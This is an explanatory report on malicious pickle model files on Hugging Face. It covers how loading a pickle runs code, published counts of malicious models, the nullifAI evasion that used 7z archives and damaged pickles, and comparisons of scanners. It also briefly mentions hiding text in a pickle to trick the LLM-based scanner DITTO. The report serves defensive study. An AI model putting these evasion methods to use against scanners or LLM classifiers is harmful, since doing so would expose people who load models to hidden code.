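# Malicious pickle models on Hugging Face and the scanners that missed them

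## How loading a model file can run code

Hugging Face runs the Hugging Face Hub, the largest public website for sharing machine-learning models. Many of the model files there use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving and restoring objects. A pickle file can run code on the computer that loads it, and some people have uploaded malicious ones. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported around 100 models with harmful payloads (code that an attacker has placed in a model file) in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. A year later, another company, ReversingLabs, described two more that the Hub's own scanner had not flagged.

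Training a model produces a large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A saved model holds those weights and often other information. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) lists the architecture (the layout of the model's layers), the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and the arguments of the training run. Anyone with the file can rebuild the model in memory and use it without training anything. Programmers call saving a model serialization and rebuilding it deserialization, or loading.

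Training a model from scratch takes a great deal of computing, so engineers and companies often start from one that someone else has trained. They use it as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PICKLEBALL* that the Hub had more than 1.8 million models, and that repositories (model folders) offering only pickle files drew more than 400 million downloads a month. Loading such a model usually takes a line or two of code. The user calls the loading function of the library the model's maker used, and that function runs pickle without the user seeing it.

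### The pickle machine

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for building an object, and loading the file means carrying them out. The comments in Python's source code define a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". JSON, a format many web services use, instead describes data, and the program that reads the file builds something from that description.

Each instruction is an opcode. The machine has a stack, a pile of objects where opcodes add or remove items at the top, and a memo, a numbered store for objects that later opcodes can reuse. It has no loops or conditional steps and cannot do arithmetic. It runs the opcodes once, in order, until it reaches STOP, then returns the object on top of the stack as the loaded object.

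Pickle has dedicated opcodes for numbers, text and lists. It cannot have one for every type of object that programmers might define, so it handles the others by fetching a function by name and calling it. The table steps through a small file that uses this method to print "hello" and does nothing else.

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports the function that the file names, here Python's `print` | `print` |
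| MARK | Puts down a marker to show where the arguments begin | `print`, marker |
| UNICODE | Adds a piece of text | `print`, marker, "hello" |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one bundle of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Takes off the bundle and the function, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result on the stack | the result of `print`, which is Python's empty value |
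| STOP | Ends the file and hands over the top item | empty |

The word appears on the screen at the REDUCE step, before the program loading the file has received any object it could inspect. The source comments list "no function calls" among the things the machine lacks, but REDUCE does call Python functions, so the phrase must mean that a pickle cannot define functions of its own.

Pickle stores a function's name and the name of its module (a file of Python code), not the function's code, according to the Python documentation's *pickle* page. A file can therefore call only functions that already exist on the machine that loads it. This limits an attacker very little, because Python comes with functions that run any text they receive as code, as Hugging Face's guide *Pickle Scanning* points out. If the file imports one of those functions instead of `print`, the text in the third row can be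 an entire program.

Hugging Face's guide shows how to add instructions to a pickle that holds one sentence of text. Fickling, an open-source tool for examining and editing pickles, inserts instructions that print a message. Loading the edited file prints the message and then returns the original sentence intact. Casey and colleagues made a similar change to a small network that recognises handwritten digits, adding a command that lists the files in the current folder. A victim may therefore get a working model and have no reason to suspect the file.

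### Why honest models need function calls

The function comes from a method called `__reduce__`, which a programmer can write for any type of object. When Python saves the object, it calls this method, which returns a function and its arguments. Python writes both into the file. When the file is loaded, REDUCE calls the function with those arguments, and the result takes the place of the original object.

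Legitimate software also uses `__reduce__`. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library whose models contain a tensor (an array of numbers) stored in a separate weights file. The tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file, along with the file's name, so the pickle stores a short instruction to load the numbers instead of the numbers themselves. The Python documentation recommends simpler methods for most programmers, but describes cases where `__reduce__` is the only option or the more efficient one.

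Whoever makes the file chooses the function, and the pickle machine does not check whether the function has anything to do with rebuilding a model. An attacker can write a type of object whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that runs commands. The victim doesn't need a copy of the attacker's code, because the file contains the function's name and arguments. JFrog believed that the maker of the most serious model in its 2024 report had used `__reduce__` in this way.

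This kind of attack targets the computer that loads the model. It differs from tampering with the model's trained behaviour, for instance by altering its weights or training data so that it gives wrong answers on certain inputs. Kellas and colleagues list such tampering as a separate technique specific to machine learning, whereas hiding code in a file is an old trick from ordinary software. Testing a model's answers will not reveal a pickle payload, which runs before the test can begin. The two techniques can be combined, though. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits, the security company that makes Fickling, mentions "indirect attacks" on a model's users under the name Sleepy Pickle, in which the code that runs at loading changes the model itself.

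### Files that contain a pickle

Few people who download a model see a file with "pickle" in its name. The standard save function in PyTorch, the main library for building models, writes a ZIP archive containing a pickle. Casey and colleagues recognised these files by the four bytes that open any ZIP file. Two other common formats, joblib and dill, extend pickle and carry the same risk. Users of the scikit-learn library favour joblib, while dill can save some kinds of object that pickle cannot.

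*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes loading in three stages. The library finds the pickle inside the larger file, the pickle machine carries out its opcodes, and the resulting objects make up the model. A file's extension is only a rough guide to whether loading it involves pickle. Qin and colleagues searched popular repositories for files with any of 13 extensions that can indicate a pickle and found 10,125 suspect files, 580 of which did not need pickle.

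The danger was publicly known long before people shared models this way. Python documentation's *3.14.6 Security*, a section of the Python 2.2 manual (2001), advised against loading pickles from untrusted sources. Before calling a function, that version's loader checked that someone had registered it as safe. Python 2.3 removed the check. According to the source comments, nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that loading a stranger's pickle was safe, and no use of pickle seemed to justify that work.

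Kellas and colleagues date the wider publicity to 2011, when Marco Slaviero gave a talk called "Sour Pickles" at the Black Hat security conference. In 2021, Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* applied the old warning to machine-learning files. The company added that it knew of no model format with a checksum, a short code that helps to reveal whether a file has changed. Python's developers cannot easily remove the feature now. They keep every opcode's meaning fixed so that old files stay readable, and a Python without REDUCE would fail on many harmless ones. Instead, the current documentation opens with the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

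### Hugging Face's scanner and its labels

Because trust is hard to establish on a site with millions of uploads, Hugging Face runs each file through ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program. ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, according to the company's guide, so Hugging Face also uses PickleScan, an open-source scanner that reads a pickle without loading it. PickleScan goes through the opcodes to find which functions the file would import, then checks their names against a list of functions known to be dangerous. The pickle machine makes this easier because it has no loops or branches, so the opcodes in the file are the ones that will run, in that order.

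PickleScan's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows a scan of a demonstration model named "totally-harmless-model". The scanner opens the PyTorch archive, finds the pickle inside, and reports one dangerous import, `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

A ReversingLabs analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* described PickleScan as a denylist, a list of forbidden functions. Qin and colleagues call it a hybrid because it also keeps an allowlist of functions it accepts as harmless. Their description better fits the Hub's labels of "safe", "caution" and "unsafe", since "caution" presumably covers functions on neither list.

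Qin and colleagues counted the labels on pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of the 8,859 files with a valid scan result, 5,840 were labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 files had no result.

A third of the scanned files therefore came with some kind of warning, but a warning doesn't prove that a file is malicious, because the scanner judges a function by its name and the same function can serve a harmless model or an attack. For example, Hugging Face's scanner marked some imports as suspicious in a language model for finding names in English text, which was made with the flair library and downloaded more than a million times. Kellas and colleagues found nothing wrong after going through the model's operations and the library's source code by hand, which is more work than most users will do. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*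 page on JFrog, whose results the Hub also displays, likewise says that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". A "safe" label is not a guarantee either. The company's guide describes the pickle scan as "not 100% foolproof" and its lists as a best effort, and later tests have confirmed these limits.

According to JFrog, Hugging Face flagged some models as unsafe in 2024 but did not block their download, although it blocked one after several users complained. The site later added more scanners, and since October 2025 a file's page has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware.

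The rule on downloads seems to be the same as before. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, as it stood in July 2026, every file is scanned each time someone changes a repository. If a scan finds an unsafe file, visitors see a warning and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove it. The page doesn't mention blocking downloads. A case from two months earlier is consistent with this reading. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model that ran shell commands and read system files as soon as it loaded. Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe, but it was still public when Ali reported it. The warnings also help only the people who see them. Trail of Bits describes them as a small tag shown to users browsing the Hub, and an engineer whose script fetches a model by name may never open the page.

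## How many malicious models have been found

Four teams have published counts of malicious models on Hugging Face since early 2024, with totals ranging from 14 to about 100. Many of those models were tests by security researchers, not attempts to break into anyone's computer. The Hub's own warnings can't be used as a count because most are false alarms. JFrog (2025) reviewed every model that Hugging Face's pickle scan had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them to be false positives, so counting malicious models requires working out what the suspicious files do.

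### JFrog's hundred models

In early 2024, JFrog was scanning each new model on the Hub several times a day. It counted around 100 models with what it called "real, harmful payloads", excluding false positives, but did not say how many it had scanned. About 95% of these malicious models used PyTorch and the rest used TensorFlow Keras, another library for building models, according to Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face's AI Platform* (2024).

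DeepLearning.AI's article *Some Models Pose Security Risk* adds that about half of the malicious models could hijack objects on the user's device. About a fifth opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands on it. Neither article explains what hijacking an object involves, so the share of reverse shells gives a clearer idea of the danger.

JFrog's main example was goober2, a PyTorch model from a new user called baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell, and the payload had separate code for Windows and for other systems. Researchers' tests usually do something harmless, such as opening a web page, but the address that goober2 contacted belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network, which JFrog took as a possible sign that researchers were involved. The model was gone from the Hub by the time JFrog published its report.

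Near-copies of goober2 appeared under another account, star23. One of them, baller13, differed only in that it connected to a machine in a data center. Its page told visitors not to download it. Users complained that another star23 model, baller8, carried a dangerous payload, and JFrog took their complaints as a sign that they were victims. Hugging Face eventually blocked baller8.

To learn what the attacker wanted, JFrog set up a decoy machine with fake secrets and the kind of software a data scientist uses. The decoy connected to the attacker's server, but no commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day. This could mean that the attacker recognised the decoy, or that the server belonged to a researcher who had no wish to go further. JFrog thought the makers of these models might be researchers or AI practitioners, but still objected because security researchers are not supposed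 to publish working exploits, and these connected to real addresses.

JFrog's headline number is somewhat at odds with its own remark that most of the "malicious" payloads on the Hub came from researchers or from people seeking bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. One payload just opened the calculator on a Mac.

JFrog's 2025 article suggests how the company could hold both views. In it, JFrog complained that scanners had marked a model with "clear malicious intent" as merely suspicious. The model's payload opened the Windows calculator, which JFrog argued an attacker could easily replace with malware. By that standard, a proof of concept (a file made to show that code can run, not to cause harm) counts as malicious. JFrog may have applied the same standard in 2024, but it did not say how many of the 100 models were tests.

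### Three later scans

Three research teams have since published counts with more detail about their methods. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) covered almost every public model on the Hub. Casey and colleagues, whose digit-recognising network was described earlier, also searched for models that other people had made malicious. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) covered uploads from six weeks of spring 2026.

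| Scan | Models examined | How the team looked for malicious ones | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, September 2024 | 705,991, from almost the whole Hub | Extracted code from the files without running it, then reviewed it by hand | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Casey and colleagues, October 2024 | 12,973, chosen in a way they do not explain | Recorded what happened as each model loaded, then reviewed suspicious files by hand | 14 | 1 in 930 |
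| Ali and Case, November 2026 | 105,000, uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026 | Loaded and ran each model, then compared its activity with known attack patterns | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |

Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models by running their tool, MalHug, for more than three months on a copy of the Hub at Ant Group, a financial technology company. MalHug extracts suspicious code from a model file and traces how data moves through it. It can detect, for example, code that collects details about the computer and sends them over a network connection. Of the 91 models, 76 used pickle or a related format, and the other 15 used a Keras feature that lets a model contain its own code. The malicious files dated from March 2022 to June 2024.

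Casey and colleagues loaded their models inside an isolated container and traced their activity for suspicious signs such as network connections and newly started programs. Of the 86 files they flagged, 14 remained after they ruled out 72 false alarms, each of which had opened a connection point on the local machine and immediately closed it. The team also checked a random sample of 383 models by hand and found no malicious ones that the tracing had missed. This is only weak evidence that the tracing was reliable, because at a rate of 1 in 930, a sample of 383 would contain fewer than one malicious model on average. The team would probably have found none regardless of how well the tracing worked.

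Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads a model and then, for most formats, runs it on made-up input. The second step can trigger payloads that run only when someone uses the model, as the payloads in 19 of the 41 malicious models did. ModelShield reports a model only if it records a harmful action, such as starting a command shell. All 41 were on Hugging Face, in pickle or in formats that can contain a pickle. Ali and Case also scanned 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other sharing sites, and found no malicious ones.

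Their figure of 41 is probably too low. As a check, they ran several other scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected by hand everything those scanners flagged. They found eight malicious models, of which ModelShield had caught five. Two of the three it missed had crashed the loading software before the payload could run. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it. The 10,000 could contain more than eight malicious models, since the check could only find those that at least one scanner had flagged.

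Ali and Case kept scanning until August 19, 2026. They found another 105 malicious models among 224,164, or about 1 in 2,100.

### How many were tests

All three teams' totals include models that were never meant to hurt anyone. Zhao and colleagues include a category for proofs of concept, which they describe as researchers' experiments that pose no direct harm. Casey and colleagues counted as malicious any model that performed a dangerous operation, such as running a command, without the user's knowledge. Of the 14 they counted, nine opened reverse shells, three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!", hacker slang for having taken over a computer. A comment in two of the browser files joked about being "extra sneaky", and the team concluded that the files' makers were trying out the technique.

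Ali and Case list the 41 repositories by name. One account, hacnho, uploaded nine of them, all with "bypass" in the name, most often in the phrase "pickle-scanner-bypass". Three more accounts uploaded 13 between them. Of the 41 names, 31 contain "bypass" or "poc", short for proof of concept. These uploaders were almost certainly testing scanners, because such names are a poor way to persuade people to load a model, though attackers could use them as cover. One of the other ten is a model that only ran a command normally used to create an empty file.

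Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was disguised as a version of the language model Qwen2. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was about 10 kilobytes. Loading it opened a reverse shell, and for three days none of the Hub's scanners flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of hearing from Ali and Case.

The other was disguised as a LoRA file, a small set of extra weights that adapts a larger model to a specific task. It collected the user's name, the machine's name, the system's list of accounts and the environment variables (settings that can include passwords and access keys). It then sent this data to outside servers.

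Even these two may have been experiments. The account that uploaded the reverse shell has "testing" in its name, and the fake LoRA file has "test" in its name. The maker's intent matters less to a person who loads one of them, because the payload exposes their machine or data either way.

The later batch of 105 contained two more models that Ali and Case call real-world malware. One started command shells as it loaded, and the other searched the user's command history for passwords and opened a reverse shell. That makes four in about 329,000 models, or roughly 1 in 82,000, which is far below the rate for everything they counted as malicious.

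The security company Rapid7 reports that attackers have used pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control a computer. In the clearest theft that Zhao and colleagues describe, the program that stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser was in a script for loading a dataset, not in a model. They found nine malicious dataset-loading scripts, which they counted separately from the 91 models.

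### Why the counts do not show a trend

The 2024 and 2026 scans covered different things, so their rates of 1 in 7,800 and 1 in 2,600 don't establish a threefold increase. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 total includes 133,058 repositories with no model in them. Without those, their rate is about 1 in 6,300.

They also examined models that had accumulated over years, so Hugging Face and the uploaders had had time to delete malicious ones. Ali and Case caught their 41 malicious models within about three weeks of upload. By September 2026, 12 were gone from the Hub, so a team that started looking then would have found fewer. The tools also detect different payloads. MalHug can find one that would crash before doing anything, while ModelShield can find one whose code looks harmless until it runs.

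The counts are also small enough that one person's uploads can change the rates. Without hacnho's nine uploads, Ali and Case's rate drops from 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 3,300. Casey and colleagues' rate of 1 in 930 is even more sensitive to a few uploads, because nine of their 14 malicious models contained the same reverse-shell code and differed only in the addresses they contacted. The team does not explain how it chose the 12,973 models in its sample, so readers can't tell whether it contained an unusual number of these near-identical models.

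Adding the 2024 counts together would also be a mistake, because the teams found some of the same models. Zhao and colleagues' 91 models include ten from star23, the account in JFrog's report. Those ten contacted machines in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and were labeled "for research use". Zhao and colleagues print the code from one of them, and it matches the code that Casey and colleagues found in their nine models almost line for line, so the nine were probably star23's models or copies of them. If so, all three 2024 counts include versions of the same reverse shell.

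Researchers' results may also include one another's test models. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate their method on gpt2-elite, a model from an account called MustEr. JFrog's product documentation, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, gives the same model as an example of a malicious find. Yet JFrog's 2024 report says the company's own research team uploaded another MustEr model to show that it could get past Hugging Face's scan. The calculator model in JFrog's 2025 article also came from MustEr.

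The 2024 scans cover the Hub as it was then, with well under half of the 1.8 million models that Kellas and colleagues later reported. No comparable scan of the whole site has followed. The two nullifAI models came to light in February 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that JFrog announced 25 previously undetected malicious models in March. Ali and Case's count is the most recent of the four, but it covers only new uploads.

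### What download counts say about victims

The fake Qwen2 model had 108 downloads when Ali and Case found it, three days after its upload, but that count does not show how many victims it had. Hugging Face counts downloads from requests to its servers for certain files, according to its page *Models Download Stats*. It does not remove repeat downloads by the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics* page, so one person or automated program, such as a security scanner or a mirror of the site, can add to the count several times. A request for a file also does not show that anyone loaded the model.

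The most downloaded of the 41 models on Ali and Case's list had 192 downloads. It was a joblib file labeled as a proof of concept, and it was not malware. One model from their later batch had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. Automated programs probably made most of those downloads, since few people would have come across an unknown model that quickly.

A low download count is also unreliable. Of the 41 models, 35 had no recorded downloads, including the fake LoRA file that stole system information. But Ali and Case must have downloaded all 41 to scan them. Either the counts had not yet updated or the two requested only files that the counter doesn't track. A single recorded download can also lead to many infections if a company copies the model to all its machines.

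Attackers can inflate download counts. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and used an ordinary script, rather than a pickle, to install information-stealing malware on Windows computers. In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), HiddenLayer reported more than 200,000 downloads in a day and said the figure was probably inflated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports over 244,000 in less than 18 hours. The high count helped make the repository look trustworthy and put it among the most prominent on the site.

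The four counts contain very little evidence about victims, which would have to come from people who loaded the models. The closest is in JFrog's 2024 report, which includes complaints about baller8 but no information on whether anyone used the reverse shell to take data from the people who complained.

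## nullifAI and the tests of scanners

ReversingLabs used its own scanning product to find the two nullifAI models that the Hub's scanner had missed. The product warned that loading them could run code, start programs and open network connections. Both models contained a reverse shell that worked on more than one operating system and connected to a fixed address. ReversingLabs reported them on January 20, 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours.

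The name nullifAI refers to the method of getting past the scanner, not to malware or a group of attackers. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like proofs of concept for that method, because they didn't imitate a popular model or use a misspelling of a well-known name. One repository was called ballr7, which resembles baller8 and baller13, the reverse-shell models in JFrog's report a year earlier. The same person may have made all three, or someone may have copied the idea, but a similar name is weak evidence of either.

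ReversingLabs' original report on nullifAI lists four malicious files, all from the same two repositories. Some pages published in 2026 describe nullifAI as a large campaign, but the report does not support this and uses the word "campaign" only once, above the list of files. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks on software supply chains, also records two malicious pickles.

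### The archive and the damaged pickle

One difference between the files and ordinary PyTorch models was that their maker had packed them in 7z archives instead of the usual ZIP archives. ReversingLabs thought this was probably why PickleScan missed them. It also made the files less dangerous, because PyTorch's default loading function can't open a 7z archive and would have returned an error. To set off the payload, a user would have had to unpack the archive first and load the pickle inside.

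The pickle inside was also damaged, and became unreadable shortly after the payload. ReversingLabs tested how a scanner and Python would each handle such a file. The team wrote a valid pickle whose payload created a text file, then damaged a copy of it at a point after the payload. PickleScan flagged the valid pickle, but it reported only an error for the damaged copy, and no dangerous function. Python also reported an error for the damaged copy, but only after creating the text file.

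PickleScan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it never looked for them in a damaged file. Loading a pickle in Python "works like an interpreter", according to a ReversingLabs analyst quoted in CyberScoop. Python carries out each opcode as it reads it, without checking the rest of the file first, so everything before the damage runs.

This experiment revealed a flaw in PickleScan but does not show that the flaw caused it to miss the two models on the Hub. If PickleScan could not open their archives, it never reached the damaged pickles.

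Mismatches like this are hard to rule out because pickle has no official specification (Applegate and Kellas 2026, *PICKLEFUZZER*). Python comes with three separate programs for reading pickles. Two load the file, while the third, which scanners such as PickleScan depend on, only lists its opcodes. Applegate and Kellas gave all three the same randomly generated pickles and found 14 differences in behavior, four of which could have let a malicious file past a scanner. They reported all 14 to Python's developers, and six fixes had come out by the time they published.

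ReversingLabs credits Hugging Face with changing PickleScan so that it detects threats in damaged pickles. Hugging Face does not own the tool. Matthieu Maitre started PickleScan, which was a joint effort with Microsoft, and Hugging Face says it joined the project because it had a similar tool. The release notes reproduced on Safety CLI's *Picklescan* page show that the contributor McPatate added support for 7z archives in version 0.0.20. The notes for that version and the next four don't mention damaged pickles, so ReversingLabs' statement is the only support here for crediting Hugging Face with that fix.

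The case also shows why a failed scan should not count as a clean one. According to its PyPI page, PickleScan now returns one code if it finds no malware, another if it finds some and a third if the scan fails. A company that runs PickleScan automatically and blocks a file only when it gets the second code would let through any file the scanner cannot read.

### What the scanners catch

Ali and Case compared their tool, ModelShield, with four static scanners, which inspect a file without running it. They used two sets of files. The first contained 84 malicious files and 252 harmless ones that Kellas and colleagues had assembled to test their restricted loader, PickleBall. The second contained the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on the Hub in spring 2026.

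| Scanner | How it judges a file | Caught, of 84 malicious files | Wrongly flagged, of 252 harmless files | Caught, of ModelShield's 41 finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Mainly by a denylist | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelScan | By a denylist, for more file formats | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| ModelAudit | By a denylist and signs of known security flaws | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | By an allowlist | 2 | 252 | 33 |
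| ModelShield | By running the model and recording what it does | 47 | 0 | 41 |

A high catch rate means little unless false positives are also reported. DynaHug, another tool that runs models, caught all 84 malicious files in the first set only because it flagged all 336 files in the set.

PickleScan caught 94% of the malicious files in the first set and 56% in the second. ModelScan's rate fell further, from 89% to 29%. The second set was probably harder because many of its files appear from their names to have been written to beat scanners. Nine of the names contain both "modelscan" and "bypass". Liu and colleagues had already shown in *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) that malicious models could evade the scanners in use. Ali and Case tried 29 published evasions on four static scanners, and none of the scanners caught them all.

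ModelShield's score of 41 out of 41 was guaranteed, because the set consists of models that ModelShield detected. The set excludes any malicious models that ModelShield missed, even if other scanners would have caught them. The other scanners' scores therefore show only how many of ModelShield's detections they would also have made.

When Ali and Case scanned the 41 models, Hugging Face's own scanner had flagged six of them and some of the files in a seventh. The Hub uses PickleScan, so one would expect a count closer to the 23 that PickleScan flagged in the comparison. The Hub may have been running an older version, or Ali and Case may have counted only its strongest warnings.

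### Which files count as malicious

ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files in the first set, but 23 of the 37 did no harm when run. Sixteen of those only printed text, four wrote files in harmless places, and three did things like opening Python's debugger. Another file had no payload and was in the malicious group by mistake.

Without those 24 files, 60 remain, and ModelShield caught 47 of them. It caught five more after Ali and Case installed software that the payloads needed. Four of the eight it still missed were written for Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux. The other four failed before doing anything, for instance because of a programming error.

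The 23 harmless files are misses by JFrog's standard, under which a proof of concept counts as malicious, but not by ModelShield's, which requires a harmful action. PickleScan's 94% and ModelShield's 56% therefore measure success at somewhat different tasks.

The results for Fickling conflict. Ali and Case found that it caught two of the 84 malicious files and flagged every harmless one. They say it could not read PyTorch archives and crashed on some opcodes. But when Qin and colleagues ran Fickling on 83 of the same files, leaving out the mislabeled one, it caught all but one. The two teams must have run Fickling differently or disagreed on how to count its errors.

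They did agree that Fickling flagged nearly all harmless files, but its maker, Trail of Bits, reported that it passed 99% of the safe files in the company's own test and caught every malicious one. That test used an allowlist for machine learning, which the company built from 3,000 pickle files in the Hub's top repositories. According to Qin and colleagues, Fickling's default allowlist permits only a few basic Python types, so almost any real model will contain something not on it. The difference in allowlists probably accounts for most of the difference in results. Trail of Bits also made its malicious files by adding payloads to the safe ones, so its test is weaker evidence of how Fickling handles files that other people have designed to fool a scanner.

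### How often PickleScan is wrong

PickleScan wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless files in Ali and Case's comparison. Qin and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%.

The team drew its 706 models from the survey described earlier, which covered popular repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It took the 685 pickle files for which the Hub had no valid scan result and the 21 that the Hub had labeled "unsafe", inspected them all by hand, and found nothing malicious. The sample left out the 8,838 files that the Hub had labeled "safe" or "caution", so the 25% can't be read as the error rate for popular models in general.

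PickleScan flagged all 21 "unsafe" models again. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in pictures. The YOLO models use `getattr`, an ordinary Python function that fetches part of an object by name, which attackers can also use. All 21 were false alarms, which fits JFrog's earlier finding about the Hub's "unsafe" labels.

The choice of models does not fully explain the gap between 6% and 25%. Qin and colleagues also built a larger test set, PickleBench, which includes the files Kellas and colleagues collected. PickleScan flagged 28.7% of the harmless models it could scan there. That works out to about 95 of the 253 harmless files from the older collection, yet Ali and Case counted only 16 false positives on practically the same files. Qin and colleagues seem to have counted warnings about unfamiliar functions as detections, while Ali and Case probably counted only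 functions that PickleScan lists as dangerous.

The broader definition also makes PickleScan look better at catching malicious files. In Qin and colleagues' test, it missed none of the malicious files it managed to scan. It could not scan seven others, which the team counted separately from its misses, but a user would still have received no warning about what they contained.

### A scanner that considers context

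Denylists and allowlists classify a function mostly by its name. Qin and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms with DITTO, a scanner that also checks what the function is used for. DITTO steps through the pickle as Python would, but records the risky operations instead of carrying them out. It then uses a language model to check whether the operations in the relevant part of this record make sense as part of rebuilding a model. For example, DITTO can identify that a YOLO model uses `getattr` to fetch one of its own parts.

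DITTO scanned all 1,051 files in PickleBench and caught all 92 malicious ones. Over three runs, it wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 harmless files, or 0.7%. It took about four seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the other scanners.

These are the best scores in any of the comparisons, but DITTO's makers also assembled the test set and made nine of its malicious files. The results depend on the language model. The main tests used a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In seven of its 20 false alarms, the model described harmless behaviour in its reasoning but then labelled the file malicious. When the team switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The missed files were plain proofs of concept, such as files that print a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes.

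An attacker could also hide text in a pickle to trick the language model into classifying the file as safe. The team tried this in what it called preliminary tests, and DITTO still detected the attack.

### Why most alarms are false

All these test sets contain a far higher share of malicious files than the Hub does. Malicious files make up a quarter of Kellas and colleagues' collection and about 9% of PickleBench. The scans of the Hub described earlier found about one malicious model in every few thousand, or one in 930 at most. When malicious files are that rare, even a fairly accurate scanner will raise mostly false alarms.

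Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, described earlier, shows how this works. The four static scanners together flagged 565 models, and only eight of those were malicious:

8 ÷ 565 = 1.4% of alarms were right.

The other 557 alarms were false. The scanners flagged only 5.6% of the harmless models in the sample, slightly less than PickleScan's 6% in the earlier comparison, but false alarms far outnumbered correct ones because the sample had 1,249 harmless models for every malicious one.

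Even a much better scanner would raise mostly false alarms when so few models are malicious. On PickleBench, DITTO raised 92 correct alarms and about seven false ones, so 93% of its alarms were right. At the same error rates on Ali and Case's 10,000 models, it would catch all eight malicious models but also flag about 70 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be right. For at least half of its alarms to be right, a scanner that caught all eight could flag at most eight of the 9,992 harmless models, or less than 0.1%.

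False alarms take time, because someone has to inspect each file or decide to ignore the warning. At the rate in this sample, scanning a million models would produce about 56,500 alarms. ModelShield avoids much of this work, but it found only five of the eight malicious models.

### The trade-off between lists and running the model

A denylist is quick to check and lets most unfamiliar models through, but it can catch only the functions someone has thought to list. Trail of Bits argues that a complete list would have to cover dangerous functions from nearly every Python library, which is impossible in practice. ReversingLabs notes that researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, had already found functions missing from PickleScan's list. Adding more functions helps only up to a point, because some of them, like `getattr`, also appear in many harmless models.

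An allowlist stops new attacks that rely on unlisted functions, but it also stops harmless models that need unusual ones. Trail of Bits found that most popular models use the same few functions, so a short list can cover most of them. It requires that a listed function not be able to run code, read or change parts of an object, fetch other Python objects or start loading another pickle.

Running the model in isolation avoids judging functions by name, but it is slower and can miss payloads that stay inactive during the test. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 0.07 for PickleScan. ModelShield also skipped files larger than 5 gigabytes and stopped after five minutes. A payload may wait longer than that, or may need a certain input or another operating system. The test machine must also hold nothing of value, since the payload runs there.

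Ali and Case recommend using static scanners and ModelShield together, but the benefit depends on how a defender combines them. Acting on an alarm from either kind of tool would have caught all eight known malicious models in the sample of 10,000, but it would also have raised at least 557 false alarms. Using ModelShield to confirm the static scanners' alarms would have removed most or all of the false alarms, but it would have missed three of the eight malicious models.

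## Safer formats, restricted loading and attacks without pickle

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, used pickle to run their own code inside the isolated environments where Hugging Face runs models. In its response, Hugging Face said it could ban pickle files, do nothing, or keep allowing them while reducing the risk. It chose the last option, "the middle ground for now", because many people are familiar with pickle and use it for tests and other low-risk work. Hugging Face also warned that it might drop support for pickle soon, but in 2026 people were still uploading pickle models that became popular.

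Hugging Face's safeguards include documentation of the risks, the scans and warning labels described earlier, and stronger barriers around the systems that run models. It has also brought in outside scanners. Protect AI, a security company, partnered with the Hub in October 2024, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Its scanner, Guardian, covers pickle, Keras and other formats, and Hugging Face says the scanner also draws on reports from bounty hunters. In 2025, JFrog began scanning all the models on the Hub with a tool that Hugging Face says was built to reduce false positives.

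According to a summary of Carreira and Quintero's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, VirusTotal continuously scans more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. VirusTotal also said it was adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan to its own service. If scanners share components, a clean result from several of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

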